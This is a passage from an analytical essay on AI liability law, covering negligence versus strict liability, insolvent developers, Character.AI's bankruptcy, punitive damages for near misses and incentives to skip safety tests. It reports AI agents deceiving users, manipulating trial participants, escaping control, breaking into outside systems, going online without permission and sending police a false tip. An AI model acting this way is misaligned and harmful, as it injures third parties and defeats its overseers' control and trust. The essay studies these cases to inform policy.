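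The public loses far more when the developer pays for only part of the harm than it does from uncertainty alone. Earlier, when the developer paid for all of the harm, the combined cost of care and harm was never more than $4 million above the $200 million minimum. If the developer pays for only 20% of the harm, the combined cost is $267 million.

A known standard deters better than a vague one when the firm expects to pay for only part of the harm. If q is the share it expects to pay for, a firm that ignores the standard minimizes its total cost by spending $100√q million on care, for a total of $200√q million. Complying costs $100 million, so the firm complies as long as it expects to pay for more than 25% of the harm. A moderately vague standard raises that threshold to about 35%. Under an extremely vague standard, care doesn't drop suddenly, because the firm was never aiming at a particular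 level, but the firm takes less care at every share. The exact percentages depend on the example's numbers.

### How the share gets so low

Several moderate gaps in liability can combine into a large one. If victims of AI-assisted fraud identify the model in 60% of cases, sue in 70% of those and prove causation in 70% of the suits, the developer pays for only about 29% of the harm.

Harm is hardest to trace when developers publish their models' weights. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log how people use it, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model privately. Ramakrishnan notes that victims of a cyberattack would then struggle to show that the attacker had used that model. Suppose a logged release would cause $20 million of expected harm, 80% of it traceable, and an open release would cause $60 million, 10% of it traceable. The developer could have to pay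 $16 million for the logged release but only $6 million for the open one, even though the open release would cause more harm.

Ramakrishnan adds that negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a jury may find it careless to choose the riskier kind of release without a good reason. But a jury can do so only in cases that victims can trace. A developer may also have a good reason for an open release, such as helping defenders find security flaws.

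Harm can also involve several parties, none of whom clearly has to pay. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), the law professor Gabriel Weil describes a user who asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides this from the user, who has been reasonably careful. The victims have to prove that the developer failed to take a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, which may be impossible. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill that would make the developer liable in such a case if neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended or could have foreseen the wrongdoing.

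The developer may also avoid paying for most of the harm when a criminal uses its model, because a jury dividing damages by fault may assign most of them to a hacker who is abroad or penniless. Other harms have no plaintiff. Weil's earlier essay, *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of a developer that publishes information about its system and so helps competitors catch up. If the leading companies respond by rushing out careless products, nobody injured by those products could plausibly sue the developer that published the information.

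Even a victim who knows which model caused the harm must prove that it would not have happened without the developer's carelessness, such as skipping a round of testing. Weil argues that this is often too difficult because AI models are opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have relaxed the requirement when it would have made the claims of a whole category of deserving plaintiffs fail. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

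Courts went further for women injured by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. The women could not tell which company had made the pills, so in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) California's Supreme Court let them recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to market share. The same approach to AI-assisted cyberattacks would compensate more victims but do less to improve safety. A developer with a fifth of the market would save only 20 cents in damages for each dollar of harm it prevented, and would also pay for its rivals' carelessness. The approach also suits AI less well because AI models, unlike DES pills, are not interchangeable and differ in their abilities and safeguards.

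Ramakrishnan also observes that judges tend to demand less proof of causation when the defendant's carelessness is obvious. A developer that abandoned the standard might therefore pay for a larger share of the harm than it expected. This would soften the sudden drop in the example, provided developers knew about the tendency and victims could identify the right defendant.

### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

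Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) is the standard analysis of defendants who cannot pay in full. A company with $5 billion that causes $50 billion of harm can lose only $5 billion. Under strict liability, it therefore chooses precautions as if the harm were $5 billion. It still has some reason to make the disaster less likely, because that protects its assets. But it gains nothing by reducing the damage from $50 billion to $20 billion, since either amount would bankrupt it.

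Shavell found that negligence can do better than strict liability, because a company that meets the standard is not liable. The first table shows the same effect. At a share of 30%, a known negligence standard still leads the firm to spend the optimal $100 million, whereas strict liability would lead it to spend $55 million. But if a company's assets are small enough, it will not meet the negligence standard.

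Ramakrishnan applies this argument to a developer that has less than $1 trillion and can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of property damage. The other carries a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion but is considerably more profitable. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, it has a reason to choose the safer release if doing so would make a jury more likely to clear it.

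The size of that incentive depends on the jury. Suppose the developer has $500 billion, and choosing the safer release would reduce its chance of losing a negligence case from 90% to 60%. The disaster has a 1% chance of happening, so the better odds are worth $1.5 billion to the developer. The safer release prevents $40 billion of expected damage, yet the developer would choose the more dangerous one if that one earned it an extra $2 billion. If the jury would treat both releases alike, negligence would give the developer no more reason for caution than strict liability.

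In Ramakrishnan's other example, described earlier, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose among three safety programmes. The table adds up the costs of each, ignoring the small effect of safety spending on the developer's assets.

| Safety programme | Chance of catastrophe | Programme plus expected harm ($ million) | Programme plus expected payment under strict liability ($ million) |
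|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| $10 million | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| $50 million | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| $200 million | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

The $200 million programme is best for the public, but under strict liability the developer would choose the $10 million one. Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both better programmes. This is plausible for the $50 million programme. If the court would never clear a developer with the basic programme, upgrading is worth the money as long as the $50 million programme gives the developer at least a 60% chance of being cleared.

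A developer with the basic programme would not spend $200 million on the best one to escape liability, because its total expected cost is only $60 million even if it is certain to lose in court. Even with a guarantee of being cleared, the best programme would be worthwhile only for a developer with assets of at least about $30 billion, compared with $37.5 billion under strict liability. Negligence therefore strengthens the incentive for a developer that is almost rich enough to pay for the damage, but strengthens it much less for one that could cover only 2.5%.

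The calculation also assumes that hindsight would not bias jurors after a $200 billion disaster. It leaves out executives' fear of bankruptcy, which may make them more careful.

### Insurance, and companies built to fail

Requiring developers to insure against the full harm they might cause could in theory solve much of the problem. A developer would then pay for its risks through its premiums, and a well-informed insurer would charge a careful developer less. But Shavell showed that a company unable to pay for all the harm will voluntarily buy too little insurance, because part of the premium would cover losses that its victims would otherwise bear.

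The available cover is also small. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.15% of the damage in Ramakrishnan's $200 billion catastrophe. Price does not seem to be the only obstacle to buying more, since Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophe might exceed the whole insurance industry's capacity.

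Insurers have also begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. When claims are moderate, a developer without insurance has more reason to be careful because it pays from its own funds, but its victims have less money to claim against. The exclusions may matter even more for a small business that uses a developer's model, because its customers may be unable to collect from either the business or its insurer.

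Some companies make themselves unable to pay by moving hazardous work into a small separate company with few assets. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins compared American industries with different exposures to hazards that can take years to cause disease in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), and estimated that attempts to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. This evidence is indirect, because hazardous industries could have gained small firms for other reasons, such as lighter regulation of small employers.

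A frontier developer cannot easily split off its most dangerous work, because the model that creates the danger is also its most valuable asset. It could more easily leave risky uses to thinly funded partners, such as a start-up that sells companion chatbots built on the developer's model. Victims could still sue the developer for its own negligence in building the model, but they would have to overcome the problems of causation and shared fault.

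### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI and the defendant in *Garcia*, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The figures suggest that the company failed mainly because of its running costs rather than the lawsuits.

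Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises a court declaration by Adams that the news site 404 Media obtained. Character.AI spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. In August 2026 it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it described as an improvement. In another filing it said that its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had contributed to its failure. The lawsuits therefore added to the pressure on a company that was already losing money.

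They may also have made investors less willing to rescue it. 404 Media's Jason Koebler argued that many AI companies have similar costs, but OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly raised new money, while Google and Meta can draw on advertising. A developer that depends on new investment is most likely to lose it after a disaster, just when its victims are making claims.

Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. According to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the winning bidder for its chatbot platform offered just over $32 million in cash and other consideration, and Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology and certain other assets. The two offers total roughly 5% of the 2023 valuation. A start-up's valuation is largely a forecast of future profits, so it is a poor guide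 to how much its victims could collect.

Only $24.7 million of the platform bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The two deals would therefore raise about $45 million before bankruptcy costs. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put the company's debts at more than $50 million.

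What injured families receive will depend on the terms of the sale as well as the price. The company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its court-approved *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the judge agrees, people harmed before the sale will generally have to seek payment from the proceeds, alongside other creditors, rather than from the new owner. The judge is due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December. The early filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not explain how the company would treat the lawsuits, so nobody yet knows how much the families will receive.

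Forty states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale rules or to how they favoured Disney, according to *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026). The judge indicated that he would overrule the objections. But the company dropped a clause that would have treated a creditor's failure to object as consent, which could have applied to families who did not know about the proceedings.

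*Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* (Stenlund, 2026) reported that Disney had hired 66 of Character.AI's 86 employees before the bankruptcy. Other companies can therefore go on employing the staff and using the technology and platform, while the old claims remain against the bankrupt company. Some families may be able to recover money from Google, which they also sued and which had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders in 2024. The families who settled in January 2026 did so while Character.AI was still operating, but those with later claims have to join the other creditors.

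### When a company has little left to lose

A company facing ruin may take risks that a healthy one would refuse, which economists call gambling for resurrection. The company's shareholders keep the gains if the gamble succeeds, while creditors and victims bear most of the losses if it fails.

Suppose a developer has $10 billion and is considering a rushed release with a 10% chance of earning $15 billion and a 90% chance of causing $5 billion of harm. If the developer faces no other claims and must pay for the harm, the release loses $3 billion on average, so the developer decides against it. Now suppose it already owes $12 billion over an earlier accident. Without the release, its shareholders will get nothing. With the release, they have a 10% chance of keeping $13 billion, and the 90% chance of further harm costs them nothing because the company is already insolvent.

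A company's managers may behave differently from the shareholders in this example. Executives could face personal lawsuits or prosecution, and lenders often restrict what a struggling borrower can do. Once a company is in bankruptcy, a judge must approve major decisions outside its ordinary business. The danger is greatest before bankruptcy, when managers know about claims that could ruin the company but still control it.

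Character.AI does not seem to have behaved this way. In late 2025, while it was losing money and fighting lawsuits, it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. That reduced the risk of new claims and probably cost it revenue. But regulators and journalists were already watching how it treated teenagers. A developer in similar trouble would find it easier to cut back on safety work that outsiders could not see, such as testing a model it used only internally.

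### Punitive damages for near misses

If a developer cannot pay for a catastrophe after it happens, a court might charge it for the risk when a smaller accident reveals the danger. Weil proposes doing this through punitive damages. In his example, an AI system has trouble recruiting people honestly for a clinical trial, so it manipulates them into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The developer can pay for their injuries, but the case shows that the system would deceive and coerce people in ways that neither its developer nor its user intended. Weil would have the court add to the damages the expected cost of the catastrophes that the same flaw might have caused.

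The amount depends on how often such warnings occur. If a catastrophe would cause L dollars of harm and there are N compensable near misses for every catastrophe, each near miss should carry extra damages of

D = L / N

Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, so its expected harm is $100 million a year. A developer with $10 billion expects to pay only $1 million of that. If near misses are 1,000 times as common as catastrophes, there is about a 10% chance of one each year, and a court should add $1 billion to the damages for a near miss. The developer then expects to pay about $100 million a year, roughly equal to the expected harm.

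If near misses are only 10 times as common, the court would have to add $100 billion. The developer could pay at most $10 billion, so it would expect to pay about $10 million a year in punitive damages, a tenth of the risk. Weil accepts that punitive damages are unlikely to deter the most extreme risks if there are only about 10 warning shots per catastrophe.

The most dangerous systems might give the fewest warnings. Weil himself describes a more capable system that behaves well until it has a chance to escape human control. Courts would then make developers pay damages for clumsy failures, while the more serious danger led to no lawsuits.

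Liability for a near miss also requires an injured plaintiff. Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that one of Anthropic's internal agents tried to fill in visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The applications were incomplete, and the police system flagged the tip as spam. The incidents may be important evidence of how such agents behave, but they caused little harm to sue over. Anthropic seems to have discovered them only months later, while searching its logs. The attack on Hugging Face fits Weil's proposal much better, because it had an identifiable victim and a known developer.

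Even with a suitable plaintiff, the court would have to estimate both the probability and the size of a disaster that did not happen. If its estimate of the probability is ten times too high, the extra damages will be too. Weil wants researchers to develop better methods for estimating these risks, and he acknowledges that courts and insurers would depend on these methods.

American law would also need to change, because Weil would award punitive damages whenever an accident showed that the developer had created an uninsurable risk, even if its conduct was not outrageous. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If the injured trial participants had lost $2 million, $1 billion in punitive damages would be 500 times their compensation. The Court had upheld a ratio of 526 to 1 in *TXO v. Alliance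 Resources* (1993), partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused much greater harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, and most victims of a hypothetical catastrophe would be outside it.

A very large award could also backfire. If the first near miss costs a developer most of its assets, the developer has less to lose from taking further risks, unless the court or a regulator restricts what it can do. The prospect of such an award also gives developers a reason not to look for near misses or record them. Weil suggests that if near misses prove rare, governments may need to back up liability by having a regulator approve models in advance, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.

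## When does ambiguity reward not looking and not telling?

A developer that fears liability for near misses can avoid running tests or reviewing logs that might reveal a danger, or it can find the danger and not report it. A vague standard makes both choices more tempting, because the developer cannot predict whether a court will treat its safety records as evidence of care or evidence against it.

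### One more test

Suppose a developer about to release a model could first spend $1 million on one more dangerous-capability test, which checks whether the model can do something harmful, such as break into a company's servers. Without the test, the model has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The developer could use the results to cut that chance to 1.5%, but nobody knows how to remove the remaining risk. Expected harm would fall from $20 million to $15 million, so the test is well worth running.

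Suppose the developer skips the test, harm occurs, and the developer has a 50% chance of losing in court. Its expected damages are then $10 million.

If the developer runs the test, its costs depend on how the court interprets the record. If the court accepts the record as proof of reasonable care, the chance of losing might fall to 30%, and the test and expected damages would together cost $5.5 million. Another court might conclude that the developer knew about the danger and released the model anyway. Suppose the chance of losing then rises to 80%, partly because the record helps victims prove that the model could have done the damage, and the jury adds $1 billion in punitive damages. The expected total would then be $25 million.

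If s is the probability that the court treats the record as proof of care, the developer's expected cost with the test, in millions of dollars, is

25 − 19.5s

This is below $10 million only if s is above about 77%. A developer that is 80% confident of a favourable reading expects to pay $9.4 million, so it runs the test. At 75%, it expects to pay $10.4 million, so it skips the test. If it thinks the two readings are equally likely, it expects to save more than $5 million by skipping the test.

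Clear law would not always be better. If courts always punished developers for what they knew, no developer in this position would run the test. Vague law is worse than clear law when the clear law would reliably count honest testing in the developer's favour.

| Change to the example | Confidence the developer needs before it will test |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| No punitive damages | 40% |
| The test lets the developer cut the chance of harm to 0.5% | None, because testing is always cheaper |

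Developers therefore have the strongest incentive to avoid tests that reveal a problem without showing how to fix it. A test that shows a model sometimes deceives its developers is likely one of these.

*Raine* already shows how a developer's testing record could help either party. In its answer, OpenAI says that GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, passed thorough testing, including tests concerning users' mental health. The family alleges that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled staff who wanted more time.

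### From toxic chemicals to frontier models

Two legal scholars described this incentive in 1997 articles about toxic substances. A person who blames a chemical for a disease usually has to prove that the chemical can cause it. This may take years of research, and the manufacturer is often the only party with the money and the opportunity to do it early. Wendy Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* argued that the law therefore rewards manufacturers for doing little research. Margaret Berger's *Eliminating General Causation* explained why a company might rationally decide against testing its products and disclosing the results.

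Ramakrishnan applies the argument to frontier AI. Companies already have commercial reasons to avoid bad news about their products, and he thinks the prospect of lawsuits adds to them. An investigation can support a defence of reasonable care, but it may also give the plaintiff evidence of causation and show that the company knew of the risk. For makers of cars and chemicals, regulators who can order tests or punish silence partly offset the incentive to avoid bad news, but AI developers face much weaker regulation. He sees no good reason to treat AI developers as much more altruistic than other manufacturers, though he does not assume that they care only about money.

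He argues that the shortage of outside experts makes the consequences worse in AI. University scientists could investigate asbestos without the manufacturers' help, but they cannot easily investigate a model that exists only on a developer's servers.

Switching to strict liability would not solve the problem. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability and negligence each make the incentive worse in a different respect. Suppose a test record for the model with $15 million of expected harm would raise a victim's chance of proving causation from 40% to 70%. Under strict liability, the victim mainly has to prove causation, so the record adds $4.5 million to the developer's expected damages. Under negligence, the victim must also prove carelessness. If the chance of that is 50%, the record adds only $2.25 million.

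Evidence of carelessness has the opposite effect. Suppose an internal memo raises the chance of proving negligence from 50% to 70%, while the chance of proving causation stays at 40%. The memo adds $1.2 million to expected compensation under negligence and nothing under strict liability. It could still be expensive under strict liability, because a jury that thinks badly of the company may award punitive damages or more for pain and suffering. Legislators could abolish those awards, but Ramakrishnan sees a serious drawback in doing so, since compensation alone may give companies too little reason to be careful.

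*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that transparency reduces the liability of responsible developers. It cites Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, lawyers and insurers about security at nuclear plants and found that thorough records of good governance could significantly reduce an operator's exposure and make insurance easier to get. In terms of the example, these operators could expect a high s. This is plausible in an industry with detailed standards that a court can compare the records against, but it may not apply to AI until similar standards exist.

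Kierans and colleagues also describe research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Critical safety problems persisted despite formal compliance procedures, and the researchers called this "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Organisations can evidently avoid looking for problems even under close regulation, so lawsuits are not the only cause of this behaviour.

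### Spending money to stay hidden

Economists following Becker had argued that a government could deter offences cheaply by combining a very large fine with a small chance of detection. Arun Malik pointed out in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (1990) that a larger fine also gives offenders a reason to spend more on avoiding detection. Because that spending is wasteful, the largest possible fine may not be the best one.

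Suppose a developer has caused an accident, and the victims have a 40% chance of tracing it to the developer. The developer can reduce that chance to 20% by spending $1 million on concealment. If damages are $4 million, concealment saves only $800,000 in expected damages, so the developer doesn't do it, and its expected cost is $1.6 million. If damages double to $8 million, concealment saves $1.6 million and becomes worthwhile. The developer's expected cost rises to $2.6 million, but the extra $1 million is spent on concealment, and the victims' expected compensation is still $1.6 million.

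An AI developer can leave less evidence without shredding documents, by keeping logs for a shorter time, recording less about what its internal agents do, or asking staff to report sensitive findings by telephone. Some of these measures also have innocent purposes, such as protecting users' privacy. Skipping a test is cheaper still, because the developer also saves the cost of the test.

Under a vague standard, even careful companies are tempted to hide their records. A developer that has taken great care but still sees a one-in-seven chance of losing in court has something to gain by hiding them. If everyone knew the standard and courts never made mistakes, a developer that had complied would have no such incentive.

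Chris Sanchirico argued in *Detection Avoidance* (2006) that a penalty for hiding evidence may lead people to hide less, but gives those who still hide it more reason to cover up the hiding. He thought well-designed investigations and evidence rules could discourage concealment more effectively than sanctions could. For AI, this might mean requiring developers to copy agents' logs automatically to a system that their staff cannot edit.

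### When a company polices itself

Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman studied a related problem in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). Companies are often best placed to detect their employees' offences, but detecting them exposes the company to liability. Monitoring therefore lowers a company's legal costs by preventing some offences, but raises them by making the rest more likely to come to light.

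Suppose a developer's AI agents, rather than its employees, cause 10 incidents a year, each doing $5 million of damage, and outsiders learn of 20% of them. If the developer pays only for the incidents outsiders learn of, it expects to pay $10 million. A $2 million monitoring system would reduce the number of incidents to six, but outsiders would learn of 60% of them. The damage would fall from $50 million to $30 million, but the developer's total cost, including the monitoring system, would double to $20 million.

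The law can correct this by making a company's liability depend on whether it polices itself. If a developer that monitored its agents and reported what it found owed only $2 million per incident, monitoring would cost it $9.2 million in total, slightly less than not monitoring. Charging more than $10 million per incident to a developer that failed to monitor would also make monitoring the cheaper choice. But under the lower charge, the developer would pay for little of the harm, so it would have less reason to limit how many agents it runs. Arlen and Kraakman favoured regimes that keep some liability for every company and make the rest depend on whether the company monitored, investigated and reported.

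Robert Innes found in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (2001) that rewarding reports has another advantage, because a company that plans to report its violations has no reason to spend money hiding them.

These schemes work only if companies can predict the reward. If a prosecutor or jury decides afterwards whether a developer's monitoring was good enough to deserve leniency, the developer faces another vague standard. The comparison with employees is also imperfect, because an employee may behave better for fear of being caught, whereas monitoring an AI agent helps mainly by letting someone stop or retrain it.

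### When lawyers run the investigation

The most direct evidence that fear of lawsuits distorts investigations comes from cybersecurity. American law protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients, and documents that lawyers or their consultants prepare because they expect litigation. After a data breach, a company can therefore have its lawyers hire the technical investigators and then try to withhold the findings from plaintiffs.

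This protection is uncertain. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report by the security firm Mandiant on its 2019 breach. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, and it had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant. The court saw the report as an ordinary business document. Lawyers could infer that a report is more likely to stay protected if fewer people read it and it is less useful to the business.

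For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to breaches, including lawyers, technical investigators and insurers. Lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements in writing, restricted their direct contact with the client and limited who could see the findings. Some asked for no written report at all. In a companion paper, *Lessons Lost* (2023), they and Rainer Böhme added data on commercial relationships and used a workshop to check their conclusions. They found that lawyers' procedures also slowed the response to attacks.

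In the studies' interviews, people who took part in the investigations said the purpose of these practices was to keep evidence from plaintiffs. The studies also show the effect of doubt about the rule itself, since lawyers would have had less reason to keep a report short if they had been certain that a full one would stay confidential. Interviews cannot show how many later breaches these practices caused, however, and technical investigators may be quick to blame lawyers.

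In the testing example, a developer that could keep its record out of court would have the same 50% chance of losing with or without the test. It would expect to pay $8.5 million with the test and $10 million without it, so it would run the test whatever it thought of the courts. Secrecy can therefore encourage developers to test their models while discouraging them from disclosing the results. However, a routine test before release probably wouldn't qualify for legal protection, because its main purpose is not legal.

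California law gives companies a separate reason to keep bad news away from senior staff. A company generally owes punitive damages for an employee's conduct only if an officer, director or managing agent approved the conduct, was personally guilty of it, or knew of the danger and consciously disregarded it. A warning that reaches only junior engineers therefore creates less legal risk than one that reaches the chief executive, who is better able to act on it.

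### What the agent incidents of 2026 show

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI had warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face (Sabin, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, 2026). On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents using an improvised message board, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. An internal team had noticed the message board about a month earlier and had also seen agents go online without permission.

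OpenAI discovered almost by accident that it was responsible for the attack. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI disclosed its responsibility publicly on 21 July. In a technical report on 26 August, it conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

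The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and by the next day had found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not detected anything.

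That search missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, as it reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In late September it found the visa applications and other misuse of public websites.

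| Incident | When it happened | When the developer identified it | When it told those affected | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | July | July | July | 21 July |
| Three break-ins by Anthropic's models | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Fourth break-in by an Anthropic model | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
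| Visa applications by an Anthropic model | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |

Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in, and then a matter of weeks to disclose it. None of these accounts shows that legal concerns kept either company from looking. A simpler explanation in the accounts is that Anthropic and the partner that built the tests both believed the models had no internet access. Anthropic said that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped. It has since built a system that blocks suspicious actions as they happen and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

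The July search is also some evidence against the strongest version of Ramakrishnan's argument. Anthropic searched for incidents that no victim had reported, found them and published a list of precautions that might have prevented them. A company guided only by legal risk would have hesitated to write that list, because a plaintiff could use it to argue that the company had been careless. But OpenAI's announcement had put every developer under pressure to check, and Anthropic could present its incidents as less serious. Developers that never searched have nothing to publish, so no one can tell from the public record how common such developers are.

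The companies' disclosures soon had legal consequences. Sabin reported that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the week of its technical report, and that other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, brought in November by the four nonprofits seeking to halt frontier development, opened with the incidents and also quoted Anthropic's warning to investors about catastrophic risk. Securities law penalises a company that hides such a risk, so Anthropic could not safely have left the warning out. Future defendants will notice that voluntary reports and public warnings were both used against the companies that made them.

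### The White House order

The visa applications led to a federal demand for disclosure. On 9 October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, said companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders wrote in a statement that Curi, Caputo and Fried published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026). Kahn called the demand the closest the Trump administration had come to mandating anything from AI companies.

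The order is itself a vague standard that officials will interpret after the fact. The officials did not define an incident, identify a penalty or explain whether "immediately" meant after the incident or after its discovery. They warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications about two weeks after discovering them, and nobody knows whether that was too long.

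A company can also disclose only what it has found. If the duty to disclose begins at discovery, a developer that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts takes on many obligations that it could have mostly avoided by not searching. The new state statutes have a similar weakness where their reporting deadlines start at discovery.

Full public disclosure has drawbacks too. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic explained that it withheld the names of the organisations in its October report partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It said it had notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. A developer can therefore have good reasons to tell the authorities more than it tells the public, which makes it harder for outsiders to recognise concealment.

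### What lawsuits bring to light

Lawsuits also force companies to reveal information. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira, in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022), argue that negligence rules do this especially well. To prove carelessness, a plaintiff has to investigate what the company knew, which precautions it considered and why it rejected them. Under strict liability, the plaintiff has less reason to investigate these things. Journalists, customers and regulators can then use what the plaintiff finds, and the damage to the company's reputation may deter it more than the award.

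The car industry provides some evidence for this. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, who found that private lawyers' investigations had helped to start vehicle recalls. Ramakrishnan accepts that the argument has force but doubts that courts should make cases harder to prove in order to make more information public. He expects plaintiffs to keep investigating even if a model's behaviour alone were enough to get their case to a jury, because proof of serious wrongdoing increases damages. The families suing OpenAI have investigated, and they allege in detail how the company shortened its testing.

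Lawsuits are better at revealing existing information than at producing more. A plaintiff can obtain the results of a test that a developer ran, but not of one it skipped. Early settlements can keep even existing records from the public. The risk of reputational damage gives a company another reason not to write down anything embarrassing. Litigation may therefore work fairly well for chatbot conversations, which leave transcripts, and much less well for a hidden tendency that only an expensive experiment would reveal.

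The law can treat ignorance as carelessness. Kierans and colleagues mention a 1932 case, *The T.J. Hooper*, in which a tugboat had no working radio and so missed weather warnings before a storm. Most tugs had none, but Judge Learned Hand held that a careful owner would have fitted one. Similarly, in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court said that a drug company can be liable for selling a drug that it knew or should have known was too dangerous for anyone to use.

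A developer cannot count on ignorance as a defence. If skipping the test raised its chance of losing from 50% to 80%, it would run the test as long as it thought a favourable result was at least 46% likely. But the victim must still show that running the test would have prevented the harm, which is much harder than showing which forecast a radio would have picked up.

### Changing the developer's calculation

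The table applies several possible legal changes to the testing example.

| Legal change | Confidence the developer needs before it will test |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| A certain $1 million fine for skipping the test | 72% |
| Juries usually treat skipping the test as careless | 46% |
| Double damages if a developer that skipped the test loses in court | 26% |
| Nobody can use the test record in court | None, because testing is always cheaper |

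A fine of the size in the new state statutes barely changes the developer's decision about whether to test. The fine would have to exceed $15 million to make the developer test regardless of what it expected from the courts. A reporting duty alone could even reduce testing, since it gives the developer another reason to avoid finding something. A reporting duty works better when the developer must also search its logs regularly or let an outsider search them.

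Keeping the record out of court makes testing worthwhile but takes evidence away from victims and from careful defendants. A narrower approach is to protect the report and leave the facts open to discovery. The 2022 federal law on cyber incident reporting bars litigants from using a company's required report as evidence but does not shield its other records. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The programme excludes accidents and crimes, so it encourages people to report near misses without excusing serious harm.

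Evidence law already offers limited protection of this kind. Under a federal rule that California and many other states share, a plaintiff cannot use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the defendant was careless before it. Courts have often refused to extend the rule to a company's own analysis of what went wrong. A developer that fixes a fault quietly may therefore face less legal risk than one that explains the fault to competitors who might have it too. Protecting prompt and complete explanations would remove that difference, provided developers knew in advance which ones qualified.

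Whistleblower protection makes silence riskier for developers. California's SB 53 forbids them to retaliate against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a substantial danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. The statute does not list outside evaluators, so it may not protect an employee who reports a concern to one.

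Employees can reveal a hidden test result more easily than the absence of a test. They may know that management refused to pay for a test, but they cannot report what it would have found. Strong whistleblower protection might also lead a secretive company to share test results with fewer employees, much as data-breach lawyers restrict access to their reports.

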